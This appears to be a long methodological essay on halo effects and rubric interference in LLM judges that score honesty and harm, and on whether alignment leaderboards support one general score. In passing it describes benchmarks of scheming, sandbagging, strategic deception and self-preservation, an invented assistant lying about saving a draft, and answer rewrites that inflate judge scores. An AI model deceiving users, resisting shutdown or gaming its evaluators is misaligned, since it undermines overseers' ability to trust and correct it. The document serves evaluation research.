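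Finally, the scoring may not distinguish the values. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a judge model gave each answer a single score for how "harmful, deceptive, evil, or misaligned" it was. A rise in that score could come from more harm, more deception or both.

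## Checking whether the judge model scores the dimensions separately

A judge model's scores for honesty and harmlessness can rise and fall together because of halo, the tendency of a rater's sub-scores to correlate more than the rated material warrants. Psychologists have studied halo in human raters since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920.

### Why correlated scores don't prove halo

Suppose a set of answers varies in honesty, h, and harmlessness, s, by equal amounts. A judge lets a fraction k of each quality spill into the score for the other:

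honesty score = h + ks

harmlessness score = s + kh

If the two qualities are unrelated across the answers, the correlation between the scores is

r = 2k / (1 + k²)

With k = 0.27, r is .50. But a judge with no spill would also produce a correlation of .50 if the answers' true honesty and harmlessness correlated at .50. To tell the two judges apart, an evaluator has to know or estimate how honest and harmless the answers really are.

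### Five criteria that moved together

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found that judge models' verdicts on different criteria were very highly correlated on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. A judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer. In one reply, it gives verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then an overall verdict, and it is instructed not to mix the criteria. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B, all now old. In one test setting, the rank correlation, averaged across the four judges, was above .93 for most pairs of criteria. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

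Real differences in quality could explain much of this. The models compared ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and an incoherent answer should lose on correctness, completeness and style alike.

Missing verdicts may have raised the correlations further. When the software could not extract a verdict, it recorded a tie. This happened to about 13% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts on each criterion in that setting, so the five verdicts probably tended to be missing together. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the problem mostly affected safety, where 33% of the verdicts were missing, compared with 0.1% for correctness.

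Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five criterion scores, f₁ to f₅, predict the judge's overall verdict:

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error

They fitted this formula and a more flexible one that added squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever fit better. The table shows the share of variance in the overall verdict that the criteria left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
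|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

A high figure means that the overall verdict depends on something besides the five criteria or is partly random. It doesn't measure halo, because a judge that copied one overall impression into all five scores would have complete halo but leave 0% unexplained. So GPT-4o-mini's relatively low figure isn't evidence that it separates the criteria better than the other judges do.

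In a further test, the judges assessed only one criterion at a time (correctness, conciseness or style). The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. Feuer and colleagues infer that scoring the criteria together did not cause the problems they had found. However, the test left out safety and completeness, and a stable ranking is weak evidence about halo. If GPT-4's answers are better than OPT-125M's on every criterion, GPT-4 will rank higher whether or not one criterion affects the judge's score on another.

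### Estimating halo from residuals

The essay-scoring audit in *LLM Judges as Raters* tried to remove the effect of real quality. Its 12 judges, from the Claude, Nova, Llama and Qwen families, scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on five competencies, with all five scores in one reply. A statistical model then predicted each score:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of a score at step k of the scale, θ is the essay's quality, α is the judge's severity, δ is the competency's difficulty, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching step k. The small correction ρ allows for differences between repeated scorings.

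The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a judge scores an essay higher than predicted on both grammar and argument, both residuals are positive. The audit's measure of halo is the average correlation between residuals over all ten pairs of competencies. The mean reported earlier was .264, but judges ranged from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to .49 for Nova 2 Lite. The older Nova Lite had .25, so a newer version of a judge can show more halo than an older one.

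Even with this measure, a well-founded disagreement can look like halo. If one judge has good reasons to think an essay is better than the other raters do, its residuals will be positive on all five competencies.

The audit was pre-registered, meaning that its author fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The planned comparison with people suggested that the judges had more halo, at .264 against .148 for trained raters. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays and the people English ones, on different criteria. The author therefore had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the people, and analysed all the raters together:

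| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07–.36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27–.58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No judge had more halo than the worse of the two human raters on either set, so there is no credible evidence that these judges have more halo than trained people. The audit does not establish whether they have less, partly because the author added the matched comparison after seeing the first result. The estimates also depend heavily on which raters are included. The same people's halo ranged from .00 to .26 when the analysis included only people, and from .36 to .59 when it also included the judges. Halo figures from studies with different raters or criteria are therefore not comparable.

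The .264 from this audit is a correlation between residuals, while the .93 from Feuer and colleagues is a correlation between raw scores, so the two results don't conflict. It is fairer to compare the .93 with the audit's raw correlations, which range from .48 to .79. These are still lower, perhaps because student essays differ less in overall quality than answers from GPT-4 and OPT-125M do. The judges and scoring methods also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies which judges have a stronger halo effect.

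### When other criteria change a verdict

A more direct test keeps the answer and the criterion fixed and changes the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines the ideal as follows. For a conversation c, a judge M should give the same verdict on criterion r in any two lists of criteria, R and R′, that include it:

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

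*Rubric interference* occurs when this equality fails. The study tests for it by comparing the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on the same criterion in a full list, by lengthening the list, by reordering it, and by adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations.

On a test set of about 50 medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on a criterion 88.7% of the time whether it judged the criterion alone or in the full list. Every verdict matched in only 36% of the conversations. If each of nine verdicts independently had an 11.3% chance of changing, all nine would stay the same 34% of the time, close to the observed 36%. The changes therefore seem to be scattered across conversations, not concentrated in a few difficult ones. Randomness can't explain them, because at least 98% of verdicts stayed the same when the researchers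 reran a prompt with a different random seed.

Longer lists of criteria made the problem worse. On answers to scientific questions, scored from 0 to 4 on each criterion, Qwen3-32B's scores shifted by an average of 0.20 points when the list had two criteria and 0.36 points when it had eight.

Unlike a halo effect, interference can also push scores apart. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged each alone, but 4 and 2 when it judged them together. An evaluator who looked only for high correlations would miss this kind of error.

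As a remedy, the study trains the judge to match the judgments it makes on each criterion separately. The judge writes an evaluation on all the criteria, and a slowly updated copy of the judge processes the passage on each criterion with the other criteria removed from the prompt. Training then moves the judge's word probabilities towards the copy's. For Qwen3-8B, the share of scientific answers on which every score matched rose from 22% to 59%. For Qwen3-32B on the medical conversations, it stayed at 36%.

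Consistent verdicts are not necessarily accurate, however. On the medical conversations, 77.3% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts matched GPT-4.1's, compared with 72.9% of its separate verdicts. After training, the figure for joint verdicts fell to 73.1%. The test set was small and GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, but these results are a reason not to treat separate verdicts as the correct ones. The study also acknowledges that related criteria may sometimes supply useful context.

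### Criteria entanglement

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a form of halo they call *criteria entanglement*, in which a judge with several criteria gives similar scores on all of them even when the answer is weaker on some. They had a language model rewrite answers to exploit this tendency while keeping the meaning. They counted an attack as successful if the score rose by at least 0.5 points for creative writing or 10 points for role-play, which uses a different scale. The table compares success rates with the rates for unaltered answers.

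| Judge | Writing, unaltered | Writing, rewritten | Role-play, unaltered | Role-play, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 22% | 4% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 38% | 15% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 34% | 13% | 21% |

The rewriting raised scores from every judge for creative writing, but it worked less well for role-play. Li and colleagues credit the difference to the role-play evaluation scoring each dimension independently. But that evaluation also subtracts points for specific faults, while the writing evaluation asks for broader ratings, so either feature could have contributed to the difference. A higher score after rewriting doesn't show that a strength on one criterion raised the score on another, because the rewritten answer may simply have been more appealing.

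Another experiment used role-play dialogues with as many as 20 faults. Judges that assessed all the dimensions at once never found more than about 15. Assessing one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. A judge looking only for dishonesty might likewise report it in an honest answer.

### What separate calls change

In the essay audit, six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 essays with a separate call for each competency. Halo fell for five of the six, and the median fell from .31 to .16. This is the best evidence that separate calls reduce halo, although the test was exploratory. The audit limited replies to 100 tokens, so the result may not hold for judges that reason before scoring.

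A judge with less halo doesn't necessarily agree more with people. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with people on 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages. Both chose the better answer, or called a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The study measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts. Using a separate call for each dimension hardly changed agreement on average when judges gave only verdicts, but lowered it for every judge when they had to write a rationale first.

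Halo is hard to detect with these answers, particularly on safety, where people called 94.6% of the pairs a tie. There were only 225 pairs where people preferred one answer on one specific criterion and the other answer on another. On the remaining pairs, a judge could do well by relying on a single overall impression.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* made a similar comparison with newer judges, each of which assessed about 5,000 combinations of a text and a criterion in both ways. Across nine sets of texts and three judges, only four of the 27 differences in accuracy were statistically reliable. Two favoured joint scoring and two favoured separate calls. Individual verdicts changed more often:

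| Judge | Verdicts that differed between joint and separate calls | Verdicts that changed when a joint call was repeated | Cost of separate calls relative to joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.23 times |

More than half of the differences between the two methods may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. The joint runs took place eight days after the separate ones, so updates to the models could also have contributed.

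### Testing a judge on answers with known qualities

An evaluator can measure a judge's halo more directly by writing answers in which the qualities conflict. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) does this with CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Some of the answers are factually wrong but naturally written, so a judge that relies on one overall impression will get at least one criterion wrong. In a factorial set of answers, honesty and harm are unrelated by design, so the answers' actual quality can't explain a correlation between the two scores.

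In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to draft a message to a colleague. The draft is either friendly or cruel. The assistant then says that it has saved a copy in the drafts folder, and the activity log shows that it did or did not. The log settles whether the assistant told the truth, and the tone of the message has no bearing on it. These are a judge's average honesty scores, from 1 to 10, over many scenarios of this kind:

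| Transcript | Honesty and harm scored in one call | Honesty scored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, friendly message | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Honest, cruel message | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Deceptive, friendly message | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Deceptive, cruel message | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When the judge scores both dimensions in one call, a cruel message lowers the honesty score by 2.5 points if the assistant is honest and by 1.5 if it is deceptive, an average of 2. When the judge scores them in separate calls, the average drop is 1 point. Scoring the two dimensions together therefore accounts for half of the effect.

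The other half of the halo remains with separate calls because the judge still reads the cruel message when it scores only honesty. Here, the evaluator could delete the message and show the judge only the assistant's claim and the log. That isn't possible when the lie itself causes the harm, because the judge has to read the lie to score its honesty.

The evaluator should also compare the harm scores of honest and deceptive answers, since one dimension may affect scores on another without the reverse being true. Repeating each call to the judge shows how much its scores vary by chance. Changing the order of the criteria, or adding an irrelevant one such as formatting, tests whether the rest of the rubric affects each score. The honest, friendly transcripts show whether a judge that scores only honesty reports faults that aren't there.

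Human raters help show whether the question is unclear. As with the factorial ratings, separate groups should score honesty and harm, here using the judge's instructions. If people also give the honest assistant a lower honesty score after a cruel message, the evaluator should reword the criterion. The evaluator should still use the log to determine whether the assistant told the truth, because human ratings can show a halo effect too.

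*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judge models with experts and crowd workers on four criteria for summaries. The judges separated the criteria about as sharply as the experts did, while the crowd workers gave each summary nearly the same score on all four. The choice of raters therefore matters, because even a judge with considerable halo could look good next to crowd workers. According to the same paper, correlations among a judge's scores don't show which criteria it separates internally. A judge could therefore represent honesty and harm separately in its activations and still mix them in its scores.

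This kind of audit is cheap. With 100 scenarios in four versions each, scoring honesty and harm together in one call and separately in two takes 1,200 calls, or 2,400 with a repeat. The essay audit used 110,571 calls and cost about $460, less than half a cent per call, although its replies were very short.

Scoring each dimension in a separate call can make a whole evaluation much more expensive. The audit in Anthropic's September system card covered about 4,100 sessions per model. With 40 dimensions, separate scoring would take about 164,000 calls per model instead of 4,100. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate scoring needed 4.9 times as many calls but cost less than twice as much, because most of the cost came from the judges' output. With long transcripts, most of the cost could come from rereading the transcript for every dimension.

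Many providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier prompt, so the evaluator should put the transcript first and the criterion last. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the opposite order, and GPT-5.6 Luna's provider charged full price for nearly every text each time it was sent. The evaluator can also save money by making separate calls only for the dimensions that are scored more accurately that way in the audit.

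## Deciding what a table of per-dimension scores can support

Alignment leaderboards often give each model an overall score and a score on every dimension. When models that do well on one dimension also do well on most of the others, the separate scores can look redundant. The evaluator then has to decide which scores to keep, merge, break down further or leave out.

### The case for a single alignment score

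Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, argue that alignment is a unified construct, comparable to general intelligence in people. They tested 24 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all of which now have successors. The 904 scenarios cover 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attacks, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. In one scenario, a user wants help polishing a pitch for a business that loses $90 on every customer. When the model objects, the user mentions having raised $2 million before. Claude Opus 4.5 judged each conversation, scoring the behaviour being tested from 1 to 5, with 5 the best.

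Across the 24 models, 95.3% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, and the average correlation was .54. Petrova and Burden used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 37 scores that captures the most variation among models. The first component captured 60.2% of the variation, and the second only 7.8%.

Chance can't explain a first component this large. Each of the 37 behaviours contributes one unit of variation, and the first component captured 22.28 of those units. In random data of the same size, it would exceed 5.34 only 5% of the time. No second component passed this test, but a real one could have failed it, because the first component left only 14.7 units for the others to share, while the random data had all 37.

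A behaviour's *loading* is its correlation with the first component. Loadings were positive for 36 of the 37 behaviours, from .232 for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) to .963 for strategic deception. Some loadings are probably low because the models' scores varied little. Nearly every model scored well on sandbagging, for example, which left few differences to correlate with the component.

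The exception was self-preservation, with a loading of −.113. A model gets a 5 for supporting a switch that can shut it down, so a negative loading would mean that models with higher general scores did slightly worse on this behaviour. Petrova and Burden suggest the opposite, that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. The loading is too small to support either interpretation, since the 95% interval for such a correlation among 24 models runs from about −.49 to .30. These results therefore give no basis for inferring from a high overall score that a model accepts being shut down.

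### Other explanations for the general factor

More capable models may simply do better on most of the scenarios. For the 19 models with a published capability index, the index correlated at .72 with the general factor, so the two share about 52% of their variation. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. An average correlation of .54 between behaviours implies a typical loading of about .73, and therefore a correlation with capability of about .73 × .72 = .53. Adjusting for capability then gives

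(.54 − .53²) / (1 − .53²) = .36

Capability therefore probably explains part of the factor but not all of it. With 19 models, however, the true correlation with capability could plausibly be anywhere from .40 to .88.

Differences between developers are another possible cause. The five highest-scoring models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Mistral's three models came last. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that shared training could produce the pattern. Shared training also means that the 24 models provide less evidence than 24 unrelated ones would.

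The size of a general factor depends on which models are in the sample. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed four capability benchmarks and found that the first component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four later ones. The groups are too small for the exact figures to mean much. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) raises the more basic problem that factor analysis assumes a sample from a population whose members all share the same loadings, and it is unclear what that population would be for language models.

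Small samples can also produce correlations that disappear in larger ones. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared how well models recognise safe behaviour in recorded agent sessions with how well they avoid harmful tasks. The correlation was −.64 among seven models and +.02 among 18. A quarter of seven-model groups drawn at random from the 18 had a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative. In a component analysis of all 18 models, no component passed the comparison with random data.

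Wang and colleagues' analysis used only five variables, and it also took its scores from separate benchmarks with different tasks and scorers, whereas one judge model produced all 37 of Petrova and Burden's scores. Because each conversation in Petrova and Burden's study was scored for only one behaviour, halo between sub-scores can't explain the general factor. But the judge could still favour a manner, such as sounding careful, that some models adopt in every scenario.

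Petrova and Burden checked the judge in two ways. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescored about 450 transcripts, and their scores correlated with Claude's at .77 and .72, with no sign that Claude favoured its own family. People rated 50 conversations, and their average scores correlated with the judge's at .84. But people and the judge seldom agreed on which listed failures had occurred (F1 = 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement).

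This disagreement is a serious problem for a claim about dimensions, because people and the judge could agree that an answer deserved a 2 while one objected to flattery and the other to a false claim. The check therefore supports the scores as measures of how good an answer was, but gives much less support to the column labels. The sample also had little more than one conversation per behaviour, too few to validate any single column.

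High internal consistency doesn't solve this problem. Petrova and Burden report a Cronbach's alpha of .978, which means that the 37 scores rise and fall together closely. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found alphas of at least .930 for models' self-reports on five traits, but those self-reports had an average correlation of only .09 with people's ratings of the models' behavior.

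Comparing benchmarks can show how much of a correlation comes from the method. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) compared five safety benchmarks using 13 open-weight models. If privacy scores measure privacy, one benchmark's privacy scores should rank the models more like another benchmark's privacy scores than like its own scores for other harms. The table shows the average rank correlations for four of their ten categories.

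| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | .84 | .81 |
| Physical harm | .80 | .80 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | .39 | .72 |
| Privacy | .29 | .69 |

Only four of the ten categories passed, all by less than .03. The analysis is exploratory, and benchmarks may use the same label for different things. Still, for privacy, the choice of benchmark affected the ranking more than the choice of harm did. Part of Petrova and Burden's factor could come from their method in the same way. Repeating their analysis with a second set of scenarios and a judge whose scores people have checked for each behaviour would help show how large that part is.

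### Correlations across models and judgments within one

Even a general factor that survived all these checks would not show that any model's judgments are integral. The seven invented models below judge honesty and harm. The last two columns are the scores a leaderboard would show, and the honesty score is the average of the two figures before it.

| Model | Honesty accuracy, low harm | Honesty accuracy, high harm | Honesty score | Harm score |
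|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 65% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| E | 80% | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| F | 95% | 75% | 85% | 70% |
| G | 95% | 75% | 85% | 85% |

Correlations between leaderboard scores can mislead readers about whether one dimension affects judgments of another. Among models A, B and C, the honesty and harm scores have a correlation of 1, although harm has no effect on how accurately any of them judges honesty. Among D, E, F and G, the correlation is zero, even though serious harm lowers every model's honesty accuracy by 20 points.

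Psychologists encounter the same problem with people. In *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) note, for example, that people who respond faster also tend to be more accurate, but an individual who hurries makes more mistakes. They also describe simulations in which every person varied along two, three or four dimensions over time, while a single factor adequately described the differences between people. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* points out that a pattern found across people may even describe no individual.

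*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying one model at a time. The researchers used prompts and training to create 73 to 89 variants of each of three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. A factor analysis of 19 traits across the variants found three factors instead of one. The first grouped power-seeking with narcissism and sycophancy, the second grouped caring about the user with agreeableness and low punitiveness, and the third grouped honesty-humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. All three factors recurred in all three models. Self-preservation had an average loading near zero on each factor.

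This doesn't directly contradict the single factor. The traits were different, and Hunter and colleagues first subtracted the average shift that each method of creating variants produced, which removed some of what the traits had in common. Their result also concerns which traits change together when someone alters a model, so it can't show whether harm affects the model's judgment of honesty.

### How much correlation is normal

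Values correlate in people too, so a correlation between a model's scores isn't necessarily a fault. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) uses as its standard answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, which follow Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values.

The study gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, a 57-item questionnaire 300 times with each of five kinds of prompt. With a plain prompt, the correlations among a model's values differed greatly from the human pattern. Prompting the model to answer as a person with one particular value, such as obeying all rules, brought them much closer. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, the plain prompt scored between 0.42 and 0.92 and the value prompts between 0.10 and 0.23. The plain prompt may have done badly partly because the models gave similar answers every time, which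 left little variation to correlate.

Human data can therefore help an evaluator decide whether a correlation between two values is unusual. But the human correlations describe differences between people, so they can't show whether one value affects a person's judgment of another. The questionnaire also measures how important people consider each value, so it doesn't establish how strongly honesty and harmlessness scores should correlate on a test of conduct.

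### When the same score describes two different models

Suppose model X correctly judges whether an answer is harmful 80% of the time, whether or not the answer is deceptive. Model Y is right about 95% of honest answers and 65% of deceptive ones. Both score 80% on a test with equal numbers of each. If a fraction p of the answers is deceptive, Y's score in per cent is

95(1 − p) + 65p = 95 − 30p

When 90% of the answers are deceptive, Y falls to 68% and X stays at 80%. When only 10% are deceptive, Y rises to 92%. A company that screens messages from suspected scammers should therefore prefer X, and one that screens ordinary customer service replies should prefer Y.

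If the evaluator publishes Y's accuracy at both levels, each company can work out the score for its own mix. The calculation assumes that the honest and deceptive answers in use are about as hard to judge as those in the test.

### Choosing what to report

The evaluator can work through the choices in this order:

| What to report | When to choose it |
|---|---|
| No score | The score doesn't measure the dimension it is named after |
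| One merged score | Raters can't tell the two dimensions apart, or the two scores always rank models alike and nobody needs them separately |
| One score for the dimension | The other dimension changes the score by less than a margin set in advance |
| A score at each level of the other dimension | The change is larger than the margin, or the data can't rule that out |

A model's score should first beat what it would get by always giving the same answer. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited, models judge whether recorded agent sessions are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score .690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, all of which showed some ability to tell the sessions apart. The score should also agree with people's ratings of that dimension and with a second test of it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's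 results make a privacy score from a single benchmark hard to defend. If a score fails these checks, the evaluator should leave the cell blank and explain why, because readers may take even a heavily qualified number at face value.

Merging two columns makes sense when they mean the same thing. If human raters can't recognise an answer as unfair but harmless, or harmful but fair, then separate fairness and harm scores count the same thing twice. The evidence for this overlap is a failed attempt to write factorial items, which pair each level of fairness with each level of harm.

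Two distinct dimensions can also be redundant for ranking models. To check for this, the evaluator has to allow for random error, which lowers the correlation between any two scores:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

Here, a score's reliability is the correlation expected between two equivalent versions of the test. If both scores have a reliability of .8, an observed correlation of .76 becomes .95 after correcting for measurement error. The correlation should also remain high among models of similar capability or from the same developer, and with a different judge. It isn't enough that training a model on one value also raises its score on the other.

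Even then, a merged score is suitable only for comparing models like those in the sample. In Petrova and Burden's results, GPT-4o averaged 3.69 overall but 1.67 on protecting users' privacy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 4.66, but scored 3.36 against attacks in which someone else writes the beginning of the model's reply. A hospital that handles patient records needs the privacy score, even if the overall score predicts it well for most models.

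Combining many dimensions into one score for deployment decisions requires much stronger evidence. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and estimated how reliably a combined score would distinguish the models. The estimate was .251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to .879, so Gringras advises against basing such decisions on a single combined score. Averages also hid opposite effects. When software split the sycophancy questions into smaller tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, so the average for these two models rose by one point.

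The choice between one score and a score at each level depends on factorial items. The evaluator should choose the largest acceptable difference before seeing the results, as Gringras did with a margin of two percentage points for the effect of such software. To justify a single score, the whole 95% interval for the difference should fall inside that margin. A difference that isn't statistically significant isn't enough, since a small test can miss a large effect.

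This can take many items. With 100 at each level, the interval for Y's 30-point gap would run from about 20 to 40 points, enough to justify reporting both levels. For X, whose accuracy is 80% at both levels, showing that the gap is no more than five points would take about 490 items per level, and showing that it is no more than two points would take more than 3,000. Using the same stories at both levels usually reduces the number of items needed, because it removes differences in difficulty between stories from the comparison.

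If harm affects honesty scores but not the reverse, the table needs one column for harm and two for honesty, one at each level of harm. If a halo effect in the judge model causes the difference, the evaluator should correct the judge before publishing anything. If tests based on general recognition theory suggest that only the model's cut-off has moved, the evaluator should still report honesty at both levels of harm until clearer instructions have removed the difference.

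A full breakdown soon becomes unmanageable, since five other dimensions at two levels each would turn every score into 32. Testing one pair at a time and reporting only the breakdowns that exceed the margin is more practical, but it can miss an effect that appears only when two other dimensions change together.

Many existing tests have no factorial items. The evaluator can still ask people to label each item's level on the other dimension, then report the score and the number of items at each level. A difference in scores between levels might come from the topic or difficulty of the items, so it wouldn't prove that one dimension affects the other. But readers would learn from it that the overall score may change with the mix of levels in the test.
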